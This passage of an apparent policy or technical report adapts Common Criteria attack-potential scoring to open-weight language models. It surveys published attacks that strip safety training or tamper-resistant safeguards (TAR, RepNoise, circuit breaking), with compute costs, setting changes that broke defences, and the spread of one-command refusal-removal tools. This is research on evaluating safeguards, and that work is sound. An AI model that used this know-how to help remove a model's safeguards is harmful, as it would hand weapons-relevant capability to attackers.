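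METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review, although it says this did not change its conclusions. At METR's request, OpenAI clarified its assumptions about attackers. The review still did not cover better-resourced groups, such as, in METR's example, a biology start-up that extensively retrains the model and publishes the new weights for others to build on.

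The study also omits some information that a rating would need. Wallace and colleagues gave the attacker's computing budget as seven figures in dollars, but did not report how many processor-hours they used, how many training steps they ran or how much staff time the work took. According to OpenAI, the original training run took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $4.2 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. A seven-figure budget could be anything from about a quarter of that cost to more than twice as much.

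They were more open about data. They named many of their sources and acknowledged that a novice probably could not have assembled some of the collections. They also described the data as fairly small and incomplete. The hacking set, for example, had many cryptography puzzles but no previously unknown flaws in real software. They did not try putting the filtered biology documents back through further large-scale training, which they thought might improve the model more. The result is good evidence that one well-equipped team failed with one general approach, but weaker evidence that every attacker with the same budget would fail.

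### Open-weight models since the study

The study's comparison models date from 2025, and open-weight models have improved a lot since. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind in overall ability.

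Later that month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered a model that Moonshot AI was about to release with open weights. Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5. The network had no active defenders, and OpenAI had used different networks, so the result does not precisely measure progress since gpt-oss. But Kimi K3 completed the attack without any malicious fine-tuning. A developer could no longer expect an open-weight model to fail such tests just because leading models did in 2025.

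### Marginal risk and inability

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI considered whether attackers could bring the model up to High and whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. An inability claim answers the first question. The second is about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models.

Either claim can be true when the other is false. A model that gives dangerous help adds little marginal risk if an equally dangerous one is already available, but it would be false to claim that it can't give such help. Conversely, a model may stay below the dangerous level and still be the most capable one anyone can download.

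Marginal risk can also change while the model stays the same. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the maliciously trained version of gpt-oss generally did better. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the work, and OpenAI found them competitive with that version. These releases from two other companies strengthened the case that gpt-oss added little risk.

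Common Criteria has no equivalent of the marginal risk argument. A product that a layman can break into in a minute fails, even if every competing product is just as weak. This is a good reason to keep marginal risk out of a model's score. If evaluators rated a model better because its competitors were dangerous, the rating would no longer describe the effort needed to misuse the model.

Defenders of marginal risk can reply that release decisions depend on it. If attackers already have an equally useful model, keeping another one private prevents little harm and gives up the benefits of releasing it. Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because a developer can do so little once the weights are public. In the abstract of their 2026 conference version, they conclude that the "net new harm" from releasing gpt-oss is limited. Casper (2025),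 in *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, similarly suggests that resistance to brief fine-tuning could support a safety case for a closed model, but that for an open-weight model it could support only a case that the model is probably no worse than existing alternatives.

This reply is convincing for a single release, but less so for a series. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 60 points on some test, the best open-weight model scores 40, and each new release adds three points. The seventh release scores 61, although every developer could truthfully say that its own model added little. Wallace and colleagues give this kind of gradual advance as a reason to consider absolute risk as well.

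Attack potential scores could help with both questions if evaluators rated the existing models too. Suppose reaching a dangerous level of capability takes 12 points of effort with a new model. The release makes the attacker's work no easier if it also takes 12 with a model that people can already download, but much easier if the easiest existing route takes 25. In both cases the new model's score is 12, so an inability claim that assumes an attacker more capable than that is false.

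Comparing gpt-oss with other open-weight models is fair only if evaluators put equal effort into each. OpenAI did not maliciously fine-tune the other models or give them the same tools, so it probably underestimated what attackers could do with them. That would make gpt-oss's marginal risk look larger than it was.

### Attacks that need no training

Many inability claims cover only fine-tuning, and some evidence supports this choice. Casper describes a comparison, led by Zora Che, of fine-tuning with attacks that rely on the wording of a request. For 64 of 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks brought out more harmful ability than the best of five wording attacks. An evaluator might conclude that a model that withstands fine-tuning will also withstand weaker attacks.

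A safeguard built specifically to resist fine-tuning may still fail against attacks that need far fewer resources. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 evaluation, covered three small open-weight models, including one trained with safety in mind from the start and one with a safeguard meant to make the model self-destruct under harmful training. The attacks involved no training. They worked through the text given to the model or through its activations, which are the temporary values it computes while producing an answer. Harmful responses rose substantially under these attacks.

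*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and adds that attackers would probably try such methods before fine-tuning. It describes the safeguards as weak because they suppress the model's answers but leave the harmful knowledge in place.

The easiest successful attack decides a Common Criteria verdict, so a defence against fine-tuning may not improve a model's rating at all. If the defence raises the effort of fine-tuning from 8 points to 20, but an attack without training still takes 3, the model's score stays at 3. The claim "this model resists fine-tuning at 20 points" would be true, but a reader would learn almost nothing from it about how hard the model is to misuse.

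The two evaluations are most relevant to the goal of ending refusals. A higher rate of harmful responses does not show that a model performs at a dangerous level, and models with one to nine billion parameters may have little dangerous ability to bring out. But the results give a developer whose claim depends on refusals good reason to test attacks through input text, activations and weights before release. The simple-attacks paper also proposes including one of the lower-effort attacks in safety training, a partial remedy that made both that attack and fine-tuning less successful.

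## Elapsed time, computing power, data and equipment

Elapsed time and equipment are the two Common Criteria factors for a modifier's material resources. Researchers who attack open-weight models rarely describe their attacks in these terms. They report training steps, examples or tokens, and sometimes processor-hours or dollars. Casper and colleagues list this mixture of measures among the unsolved problems of testing. An evaluator has to convert between the measures to score an attack, and no single measure provides enough information to do so.

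### Steps, tokens, GPU-hours and dollars

In one training step, the algorithm processes a batch of examples and then adjusts the weights once. A batch can hold one example or thousands, so the number of steps is a poor measure of the computation required. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, estimated the computation used by several 1,000-step attacks on the same 8-billion-parameter model. The smallest took 4.4 × 10¹⁷ operations. The largest took 2.5 × 10¹⁸, almost six times as many, because its batches were twice the size and its texts were apparently longer.

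A token count accounts for batch size and text length, but not for the extra computation each token takes in a larger model. GPU-hours, which measure time on the type of processor most developers use for training, account for model size but depend on the chip and on how efficiently the software uses it. Converting GPU-hours to dollars also requires a rental price, which varies with the supplier and the date.

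Common Criteria scores calendar time, which is the hardest measure to infer from the others because processors work in parallel. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. One model took about 15,632 GPU-hours, or five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips. A server with eight H100s would need 81 days for the same work at the same efficiency. Five days scores 1 point for elapsed time and 81 days scores 10, although the rental bill is the same.

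Adding processors shortens a training run only up to a point, because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. Separate trials can all run at once. Extra processors do not reduce the time people spend finding data, writing code and reading the results, which may well be most of the calendar time in a small attack.

A Common Criteria score covers the whole effort of creating an attack, including failed trials. If a modifier tries 40 combinations of settings and only the last works, all 40 runs count, even if a paper describes only that one.

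### The price of one attack

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their own models on biology texts to see whether the models would learn what the original training had left out. The longest attacks ran for 10,000 steps, each using 16 examples of up to 2,048 tokens. That is at most 328 million tokens, and they report 305 million.

A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter per token, about two to produce the output and four to work out how to adjust the weights:

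6 × 6.9 billion parameters × 305 million tokens ≈ 1.26 × 10¹⁹ operations

While training their models, O'Brien and colleagues measured an average of 558 trillion operations a second on each H100, or 56% of the chip's theoretical maximum. At that speed:

1.26 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (5.58 × 10¹⁴ per second) ≈ 22,600 seconds ≈ 6.3 GPU-hours

At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the attack costs about $13. This figure also assumes that the modifier adjusts all the weights, matches the measured efficiency, pays for no idle time, succeeds on the first attempt and already has the data.

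Real runs usually take more GPU-hours than this rule gives. For the original training, it gives about 11,300, but O'Brien and colleagues report 15,632. They also state that their fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two H200s, a newer chip. If each attack took that long, it used 34 GPU-hours and would cost $68 at the same price. If all four runs together took that long, the average was 8.5 GPU-hours, or $17. Either figure fits the estimate by Casper and colleagues that thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars. They also suggest that such attacks may take minutes, but that would require many more processors or a smaller job.

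Forty trials instead of one would take about 250 GPU-hours and cost $500. A 70-billion-parameter model that uses every parameter for every token would need about 64 GPU-hours, or $128, per trial to process the same tokens.

A larger model also needs more memory. Adjusting all the weights with a standard method takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter, or 110 gigabytes for the smaller model and 1,120 for the larger one. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the smaller model would need at least two chips and the larger one at least fourteen. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged, needs much less memory. It reduces the arithmetic by a smaller share, which Qi and colleagues estimate at about a fifth.

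The forum commenter proposed budgets of $1 million for enthusiasts and 1% to 10% of the original training cost for a state. At $2 per GPU-hour, training the 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch costs about $31,000, so 1% is roughly $300, and $1 million would pay for the full training more than thirty times. For gpt-oss, 1% is about $42,000. A state's 1% budget exceeds the enthusiasts' $1 million only for a model that cost more than $100 million to train. A budget should therefore be given both as an absolute amount, to show who can afford the attack, and as a share of the original training cost, to show when a modifier might as well train a new model.

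### Where rented computing power belongs

A cluster of 128 H100s seems to count as specialised equipment, which adds 4 points, because it is similar to the hundreds of linked PCs in Common Criteria's examples. But it might also be "very expensive" and therefore bespoke, which adds 7 points. The standard gives no price threshold for "very expensive". Buying the 128 H100s would cost $3.2 million at an assumed $25,000 each, while renting them for five days costs $31,000.

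The rental cost is the better guide, because the factor measures how hard it is for the attacker to get the use of the equipment. Ownership makes no difference to the attack. On that reading, the levels could be:

| Level | Illustrative meaning for computing power |
|---|---|
| Standard | A single server that anyone can rent by the hour |
| Specialised | A cluster that takes a contract, a supplier's approval or technical work to set up |
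| Bespoke | Computing power so costly or closely rationed that few organisations can get it |

The line between the first two levels will move as renting gets easier and cheaper, so a rating should carry a date.

Renting also lets a modifier use more equipment to finish sooner. For example, repeating the full 15,632 GPU-hours of training, ignoring preparation, scores 0 for equipment and 10 for time on one eight-chip server. On the cluster, it scores 4 for equipment and 1 for time. Evaluators must use the combination with the lowest total, so these two factors add 5 points instead of 10. On the material factors alone, even retraining the whole model without its safeguards would stay in the Basic band.

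Such a large job scores this low because the two factors barely measure scale. Once computing power counts as bespoke, spending a hundred times as much on it does not raise the score unless another step needs a different type of bespoke equipment. An evaluator should record the GPU-hours next to the level so that readers can distinguish a $100,000 attack from a $10 million one.

### TAR and the attacks that its developers did not try

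Tests of TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) show that an attack's outcome depends heavily on details that a budget of "500 steps" leaves out. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with limited computing power, who might fine-tune for 500 steps but will not use a significant fraction of the computing power that the original training took.

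To build the safeguard, they first scramble the model's internal handling of a dangerous subject. They then simulate fine-tuning attacks, each 64 steps long, and adjust the weights so that the attacks fail. Over 750 rounds, the training minimises

λ₁ × (loss on dangerous text after a simulated attack) + λ₂ × (loss on ordinary text)

The first loss is low if the attacked model's next-word predictions are still highly uncertain on dangerous text. The second is low if the model still performs well on ordinary text. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative weight of the two losses.

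Tamirisa and colleagues ran 26 fine-tuning attacks on a model with the biology version of the TAR safeguard. They measured the results with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge that is close to weapons knowledge but harmless in itself. Guessing scores 25%, and the undefended model scored 70.5%. After the attacks, the TAR model averaged 35.2%, while models with four other safeguards averaged between 61% and 66%. TAR also made the model less useful, lowering its general knowledge score from 67.3% to 54.7%.

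The average overstates TAR's resistance to the strongest attacks. Six of the 26 attacks raised the TAR model's score above 50%, and the most successful raised it to 68%, almost the undefended level. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR was less reliable against methods like LoRA and some unfamiliar learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights). Under Common Criteria, the 68% attack would determine the verdict if it were also the successful attack that took the least effort, however many others failed.

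Qi and colleagues then ran three of the attacks five times each with the original code and settings, changing only the random order of the training examples. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third reached about 45%. Those results were within the range of the repeats, but each attack also exceeded 60% at least once. An attacker could therefore break the safeguard by running the same attack a few more times.

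Other small changes had similar effects. The attacks worked more consistently when Qi and colleagues replaced the original training program with a widely used one, or when they changed how the learning rate varied during the run. They suspect that TAR worked mainly by making the first steps of training unstable. A run with the new learning-rate schedule took no more computing than one with the old schedule, roughly 9 × 10¹⁷ operations. Under the assumptions above, that takes less than half an hour on one H100 and costs about a dollar.

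They found the same fragility in RepNoise, the defence by Rosati and colleagues that the forum commenter had questioned. Its developers had tested it with the examples in a fixed order. At two of the three learning rates, the worst of five runs with shuffled examples left the model almost as harmful as an undefended one.

The score also depended on the test method. An early TAR model scored about 25% on WMDP when the evaluators looked only at which answer letter the model rated most likely. When Qi and colleagues put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers, it scored above 45% without any further training. A later version fixed this weakness, but it often answered basic biology questions with gibberish, and its score on school mathematics fell from 74% to 5%.

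### Whether training data needs its own factor

O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands. That person already has the hardware, code and skill, and the extra steps take little computing power. They suggest that good data may be the real obstacle.

The models trained by O'Brien and colleagues provide the best evidence for this. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens, and the stricter of their two filters for risky biology removed about 8% to 9% of the training documents. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power. On the WMDP biology questions that other models could not answer from the options alone, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered ones about 34%. The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning on up to 305 million tokens of relevant text better than models with safeguards added after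 training, by more than a factor of ten according to O'Brien and colleagues.

Even so, they concede that 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, about 0.06% of the original training, is "not a very large amount". The models are also small and, by design, not competitive with others of their size. Multiple-choice questions test recall better than practical skill. Stronger attacks than the four runs they report may exist.

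Modifiers can remove some safeguards by fine-tuning on almost any text, but adding knowledge that a model never had requires text that contains it. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a model protected by RepNoise on 100 harmless examples, which largely restored the harmful answers that RepNoise was meant to remove. They also restored much of the TAR model's score with biology text that the safeguard was supposed to leave alone. O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful subjects, but did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of risky biology.

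Such text can cost far more than the computing. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make. That sum also covers chemistry and hacking, and they estimate that a comparable set of training documents might cost tens of thousands of dollars, still thousands of times the $13 for computing. They expect truly hazardous material to be harder to assemble, but nobody knows how closely the effort put into a dataset is related to the damage it does.

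Casper and colleagues are less sure that data is a serious obstacle. One reason for doubt is that a modifier can sometimes give the model a document while using it, instead of training it on that document. Circuit breaking stopped O'Brien and colleagues' models from using such documents, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. However, a person who can find the right document may not need much help from the model.

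None of the five Common Criteria factors fits data well. The "knowledge of the product" factor covers information about the model, such as a list of what the developer filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues kept the removed documents private, so an attack that relied on them would score points under this factor. The factor does not cover a virology textbook, because the textbook is not information about the model. Elapsed time and expertise cover the work of writing a dataset, but not the difficulty of obtaining one that somebody else controls.

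Equipment is the closest match, because it already distinguishes things that are easy to get from things that are specially made or under controlled distribution. An illustrative scale for data could follow it:

| Data | Example | Matching equipment level |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Wikipedia articles | Standard |
| Purchasable | A licensed collection of technical manuals | Specialised |
| Expert-made | Worked solutions that specialists write and check | Bespoke |
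| Controlled | Records that an institution shows only to approved staff | Bespoke |

The main argument for rating data and computing power separately is that they are poor substitutes for each other. If they share a factor, a high score for one can hide differences in the other. For example, an attack that needs expert-made data scores 7 whether it runs on one rented server or on a specialised cluster.

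The argument against scoring data as a separate factor is that the pass marks are based on five factors. Suppose an attack scores 8, which is Basic, and an evaluator adds 7 points for data. The total becomes 15, which is Moderate, and the model now appears to meet AVA_VAN.3 although the attack is no harder than before. The evaluator could also count the same work twice. If specialists spend three months writing the data, the attack already scores points for their time and expertise.

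The best compromise is probably to list data separately in the attacker budget but score it under equipment until somebody sets new pass marks. The entry should describe what it takes for modifiers to get the data now, which may differ from what it took to make. The WMDP biology documents, for example, took experts and a large budget to produce, but researchers can now apply for a copy.

### Searching for the strongest attack

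The TAR results suggest that a test with fixed settings measures the tester's choices as well as the model. To address this, *TamperBench* used a program to try 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of 21 open-weight models with nine types of attack, 7,560 runs in all. Among the runs in which a model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general test, the program kept the one that made the model most willing to help with harmful requests. Without that limit, the search picked a run in which one model's score fell from 59% to 18%.

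Harmfulness scores run from 0 to 1, and each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. Five of them had extra defences, including TAR. The main tests covered models of up to 8 billion parameters, but smaller searches reached 0.86 on a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.93 on one with 70 billion. Those searches used 64 harmful examples, which one person could write in a day or two.

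*TamperBench* also shows that the attacker's budget can determine whether a defence appears to work. In one experiment, the weaker attack ran for at most 64 steps, and only 2% of its training data was harmful. Against this attack, a defence called Booster, with settings tuned for the purpose, cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every defended model in the experiment scored at least 0.82. A developer who reported only the first result would be accurate but could mislead readers about how well the defence works.

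These experiments tested whether models refuse, so they do not contradict the *Deep Ignorance* results, which concern knowledge the models lack. A 40-trial search against filtered models would be a valuable next test and, by the estimate above, would cost around $500 for each type of attack.

Most evaluations measure a model only before and after an attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, instead test it every 100 steps during a 500-step attack. At each point they multiply two numbers: safety, which is the share of WMDP biology questions the model gets wrong, and capability, its average score on three general tests. The "tamper resistance integral" adds up these products over the whole attack:

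TRI = ∫₀ᵀ safety(*t*) × capability(*t*) d*t*

Here *t* is the training step and *T* is the last step. The published values are all below 1, so they appear to be averages over the run. Because the score multiplies safety by capability, a safe but useless model cannot score high. The TAR model came last of eleven, at 0.145, because its safety averaged 0.917 but its capability only 0.144. An undefended Llama model of similar size scored 0.316, and the best of the three defended models scored only slightly higher, at 0.321.

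The curve is more useful than the integral for rating an attack, because an attack potential score depends on when the attack first succeeds. For example, two models could both keep a capability of 0.6 for 500 steps, while the first model's safety stays at 0.75 for 400 steps and then drops to 0.30, and the second's stays at 0.66 throughout. The average product of capability and safety is about 0.40 for both, but a modifier who needs safety to fall to 0.30 succeeds only with the first model, after 400 steps.

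Dahlgren and Muhamed also found that models sometimes recovered for a while during an attack. A test run only at the end may therefore miss the most dangerous version, which a modifier could save.

### From thousands claimed to hundreds found

Casper and colleagues observe that developers often report that their defences resist harmful fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best resist only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. *TamperBench* cites this observation but gives both figures in steps, which makes the gap look larger than the original wording supports.

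Part of the gap may come from the units, since some tests count examples and others count steps. Training on 10,000 examples takes 2,500 steps in batches of four, as in the tests of RepNoise, but about 156 in batches of 64. A defence that survived 10,000 examples in batches of 64 in one test, then failed after 300 steps with the same batch size in another, would have withstood more training in the second test.

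O'Brien and colleagues' comparison of earlier attacks shows that step counts can be misleading. The longest attack by Łucki and colleagues processed one example per step for up to 3,000 steps, or up to 3,000 examples in total. Qi and colleagues used up to 1,000 steps with up to 64 examples in each, or up to 64,000 examples. O'Brien and colleagues' own attack used ten times as many steps as Qi and colleagues' but processed only two and a half times as many examples.

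But differences in units do not explain why TAR fell short of its original claim. According to Qi and colleagues, its developers first claimed resistance to 5,000 steps across 28 attacks. The published paper claims hundreds of steps across 26 attacks. Qi and colleagues broke the safeguard with runs of 1,000 steps, some of which used the developers' own settings. RepNoise also failed at the number of examples it was claimed to withstand.

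The more important cause is probably the difference in how developers and outside testers search for attacks. A developer who tests a few settings and reports the average is measuring how the defence usually performs. An outside tester needs only one attack that works, and can design it after studying the defence. The outside tester's approach is closer to that of the Common Criteria, so those results should carry more weight in an inability claim.

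O'Brien and colleagues note that published step counts usually give the full length of a run, and that some attacks succeeded well before the end, so "several hundred steps" may overstate the effort required. The 10,000-step figure in *Deep Ignorance* comes from the people who built the defence. An inability claim that relied on it would be much stronger if outsiders had also tried to defeat the defence.

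### A budget that others can repeat

Qi and colleagues cite the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. An equivalent statement of a model attacker's resources has to be longer, because the attacker has many more choices. The right-hand column uses the attack on the filtered models as an example.

| Item | What the budget should state | Example from O'Brien and colleagues |
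|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact weights and number of parameters | Filtered models with 6.9 billion parameters |
| Method | Which weights the attack changes, and with what software | All the weights in two runs, LoRA in two |
| Data | Source, amount, cost and access | 24,453 biology documents, available on application |
| Training | Steps, batch size, tokens and passes over the data | 10,000 steps of 16 examples; 305 million tokens; two passes |
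| Computing | Type and number of chips, GPU-hours, dated price | Two H200s for about 17 hours |
| Search | Settings tried, trials, random orders and rule for choosing the result | Four runs at one learning rate |
| Success | Test, threshold, permitted loss of ability and times of measurement | Biology questions, with and without answer options shown |

The budget should also include staff time, counting data preparation and failed attempts. Another team cannot tell from a sum of money alone, such as the one OpenAI gave for the gpt-oss study, how many runs to make or when to stop.

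The search needs the most detail because the published results differed most there. Qi and colleagues recommend repeating each attack with several random orders, using well-tested attack software, and reporting the worst result for the defence. If a claim covers all fine-tuning, the search must cover the relevant settings thoroughly. If the search is narrower, the developer should limit the claim to what was tested, for example "40 trials of LoRA on public data, with learning rates in this range".

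A developer should also report the cost of finding the right settings separately from the cost of the successful run. In the example above, the search might take 40 trials and $500, but anyone who already knew the settings could repeat the attack for $13.

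## Expertise, knowledge and access: the first attacker and the followers

Repeating a known attack takes less skill and money than working it out. Evaluators therefore have to decide whether they are rating the first attacker or a follower before they rate expertise. The choice matters more for released models than for most products, because anyone who modifies a model can share the modified version.

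### Skill in machine learning and in biology

The expertise levels in the general Common Criteria method are fairly loose. Smart card evaluators use tighter definitions from ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). ENISA is the EU's cybersecurity agency. Under its definitions, a proficient attacker can follow an existing procedure and adjust the settings it describes. An expert can also invent attacks, adapt them to an unfamiliar defence, or put into practice a method known only from a research paper. For models, the levels could be:

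| Level | Points | Illustrative meaning for modifying a model |
|---|---|---|
| Layman | 0 | Can download a model and chat with it |
| Proficient | 3 | Can follow a published fine-tuning recipe |
| Expert | 6 | Can devise an attack on a new safeguard, or adapt an old one to it |
| Multiple experts | 8 | Separate steps need experts in different fields, such as machine learning and virology |

When an attack needs several skills, evaluators normally use only the highest level. An attack that needs an expert in biology but only proficiency in fine-tuning therefore scores 6. If it needs an expert in each field, it scores 8, since machine learning and biology are clearly separate fields.

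The two-point difference probably understates how hard it is to bring two experts together. An attack that takes a month instead of two weeks also scores two points more, but a small criminal group may find it much easier to wait another two weeks than to recruit a virologist. For a state laboratory that already employs both experts, the requirement would add almost no difficulty. The rating should therefore name the fields and give the level of expertise needed in each.

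Evaluators should count only the skill needed to reach the defined result. Suppose the result is a model that can correct mistakes in laboratory protocols. The modifier may need a biologist to choose training material and recognise wrong answers, but doesn't need anyone who can carry out the protocols. If the modifier can get a dataset that specialists have already written, even the biologist may be unnecessary. If the defined result is only that the model stops refusing requests, the modifier usually needs no knowledge of biology.

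A biologist who retrains a model may have little use for it, since it mostly repeats what they already know. The greater danger is that they give it to people without biology training. A score of 8 for the biologist's team would not measure the skill those people need to use it.

Evaluators also have to discount their own advantages. ENISA instructs laboratories to rate how difficult an attack would be for outsiders, ignoring the laboratory's own unpublished procedures. A developer's red team should likewise ignore its in-house training software when rating attacks.

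### AI agents as the modifier's help

An AI agent is a model that can write code, run it and act on the results for hours at a time. Agents can now do much of the machine learning work that a modifier would otherwise have to learn or hire someone to do. Malicious fine-tuning uses the same methods as post-training, the stage that turns a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into a useful assistant. Several studies in 2026 measured how well agents do post-training.

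In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave each AI agent a small base model, a test to improve its score on, one H100 chip and ten hours. The agents could use the internet but received no starter code or training data. The best one raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%, and a later version of *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9%. The official assistant versions of the same models scored 51.1%. Agents did better on narrow goals. One trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of calling software functions, while Google's own version scored 67%.

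In one run, an agent working without help ran out of time on its first attempt at training, after almost six hours. It then cut the dataset to a tenth of its size, tried again, fixed a missing file and trained once more, which raised the model's coding score from 0% to 37%. The agent cost $4.62 to run, and Rank and colleagues put the chip rental at no more than about $30.

With more resources, agents have matched professional work on a small model. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) set four copies of Claude Opus 5.5, each with eight processors, to work on a 4-billion-parameter base model. In 104 hours, the agents raised its average score on six tests from 15.9 to 67.3, slightly above the 66.5 of the vendor's assistant version. They also matched that version on a second set of tests they didn't know about. The work cost about $12,000. Nobody gave the agents research advice, but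 people had built the system that ran their experiments, and an operator kept the machines running.

A modifier can use an open-weight agent instead of a hosted one, whose provider might block the work. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes an open-weight agent with 35 billion parameters that outperformed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on PostTrainBench.

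The agents' skill is closest to ENISA's "proficient" level. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, analysed 1,338 PostTrainBench runs and found that the agents were good at fixing bugs and tuning settings. But they changed strategy, for example by switching to another training method or source of data, in only 74 of 3,557 steps (2.1%) from one training run to the next. In a further experiment, a second AI reviewed an agent's work, and the agent adopted all 22 of its suggestions about execution but none of its 21 about strategy. When a person told the agent midway to switch strategy, it scored up to 17 points higher than when left alone.

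The newer agents that Zhou and colleagues used were somewhat more inventive. They combined several known methods, merged each other's models, and made one useful change to the reinforcement learning. But all four settled on the same public dataset within an hour, and they rarely checked whether the answers in their data were correct. A modifier with no training in biology could easily miss wrong answers too.

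All these studies measured ordinary abilities such as mathematics and coding. Defeating a safeguard that resists fine-tuning may require the change of plan that agents seldom make. It is also unclear how well a layman could direct an agent, since machine learning researchers set up every run.

An AI agent could count as expertise, because it replaces a skilled person, or as equipment, because the attacker rents or downloads it. Evaluators in other fields have only begun to consider this. O'Donoghue (2026), in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, lists agentic AI as a "new topic" under the time needed to find a weakness. GlobalPlatform is an industry body that sets standards for secure devices.

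The best solution is probably to record the agent as equipment and rate expertise by the skill the person still needs. ENISA already counts online services as equipment and treats anything with a purchase price of up to €10,000 as standard, so an agent that costs a few dollars to run would add no points under the general method. Suppose an attack takes an expert two weeks without an agent (6 + 2 = 8 points) and a proficient person one week with an agent (3 + 1 = 4). The attack scores 4, because evaluators use the easiest route. Adding points for the agent's own skill would count expertise that the attacker doesn't have to acquire.

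Simpler software can also lower the skill required. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports that removing refusals took working knowledge of a model's internals until November 2025, when a free tool reduced the job to one command. People published about 89 refusal-removed models a month in the 22 months before that, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The expertise rating for removing refusals from models the tool handles has probably fallen to layman.

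### What a developer can still keep private

An attack that needs only the weights scores 0 for knowledge of the product, because anyone can inspect them. The developer may still keep the training data, filtering rules and safeguard details private. An attack that needs this information could score 7 points (sensitive) or 11 (critical), and 11 points would put it in the Enhanced-Basic band even without any points for time or skill.

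Evaluators should award these points only if the attack depends on the secret. For example, an attacker who can use other biology texts doesn't need the documents that O'Brien and colleagues withheld. An attacker may not need to know how a safeguard works either, because someone who has the weights can try several attacks and keep the one that succeeds. Evaluators should count the extra trials under elapsed time.

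In *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, Breier and Hou (2026) propose a strict rule for car electronics, where engineers rate attacks on much the same five factors. All information counts as public unless evidence shows that the attacker needs controlled information and could not recover it from another unit of the same type. Every downloaded copy of a model is another unit of the same type. ENISA adds that a site audit must support a developer's claim to keep information sensitive or critical. A model developer who wants points for such information should have to show who can see the training data and how the company protects it.

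Evaluators can also underestimate what the public already knows. Ruiz Gualda (2009), in *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch*, criticised the Common Criteria methodology (CEM) for expecting evaluators to search conference papers and theses only from AVA_VAN.3 upwards, even though attackers can read them whatever level a product claims. Laboratories also have limited resources, while Ruiz Gualda described attackers' resources as unlimited and put the real world "two steps in front".

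If evaluators overestimate the effort an attack takes, they may score it above the claimed level, and the developer then has no obligation to fix the weakness in the product.

Ruiz Gualda expected laboratories to do better on products in restricted settings, where access and inside knowledge count for more, and to struggle with products that anybody can obtain. Open-weight models are an extreme case of the second kind, and researchers regularly publish attacks on them, often with code. An evaluator who ignored research papers would have missed the attacks by Qi and colleagues on TAR, so even a modest inability claim needs a thorough literature search.

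### Unlimited access

The window of opportunity factor adds no points to any open-weight model's score, because someone who has downloaded the weights can work on them indefinitely without having to avoid detection or risk losing an account.

Breier and Hou score access according to who the attacker is. Owners have unlimited access to their own cars and score 0. A workshop has a car for hours or days and scores 4, while a stranger who would have to remove a part and put it back unnoticed scores 10. An analyst with a spare part of the same type also scores 0, because a discovery about the spare applies to every identical part. A person who downloads a model has unlimited access to it, as the owner does, and anything they discover applies to every identical copy, as with the analyst's spare part.

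Smart card evaluators replace this factor with the number of cards an attack uses up. That number doesn't help distinguish between models either, because copying a file takes almost no effort and a failed experiment leaves the original intact.

Access scores zero for every open-weight release, so it cannot distinguish one release from another, and it makes high totals harder to reach. An attack that needs 15 points' worth of time, skill and equipment is rated Moderate when access is unlimited. The same attack on a machine in a guarded building could score 25, which is Beyond High. The lower score for the model is correct, but developers should not expect a model to reach the same levels as well-guarded hardware.

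Registration does little to restrict access. Some of the modified models from *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), a study of refusal removal, are behind a Hugging Face gate that approves every request automatically. The paper notes that the gate records who obtains the weights but does not limit who can. A developer who approved only vetted applicants could restrict access only until one of them passed on a copy.

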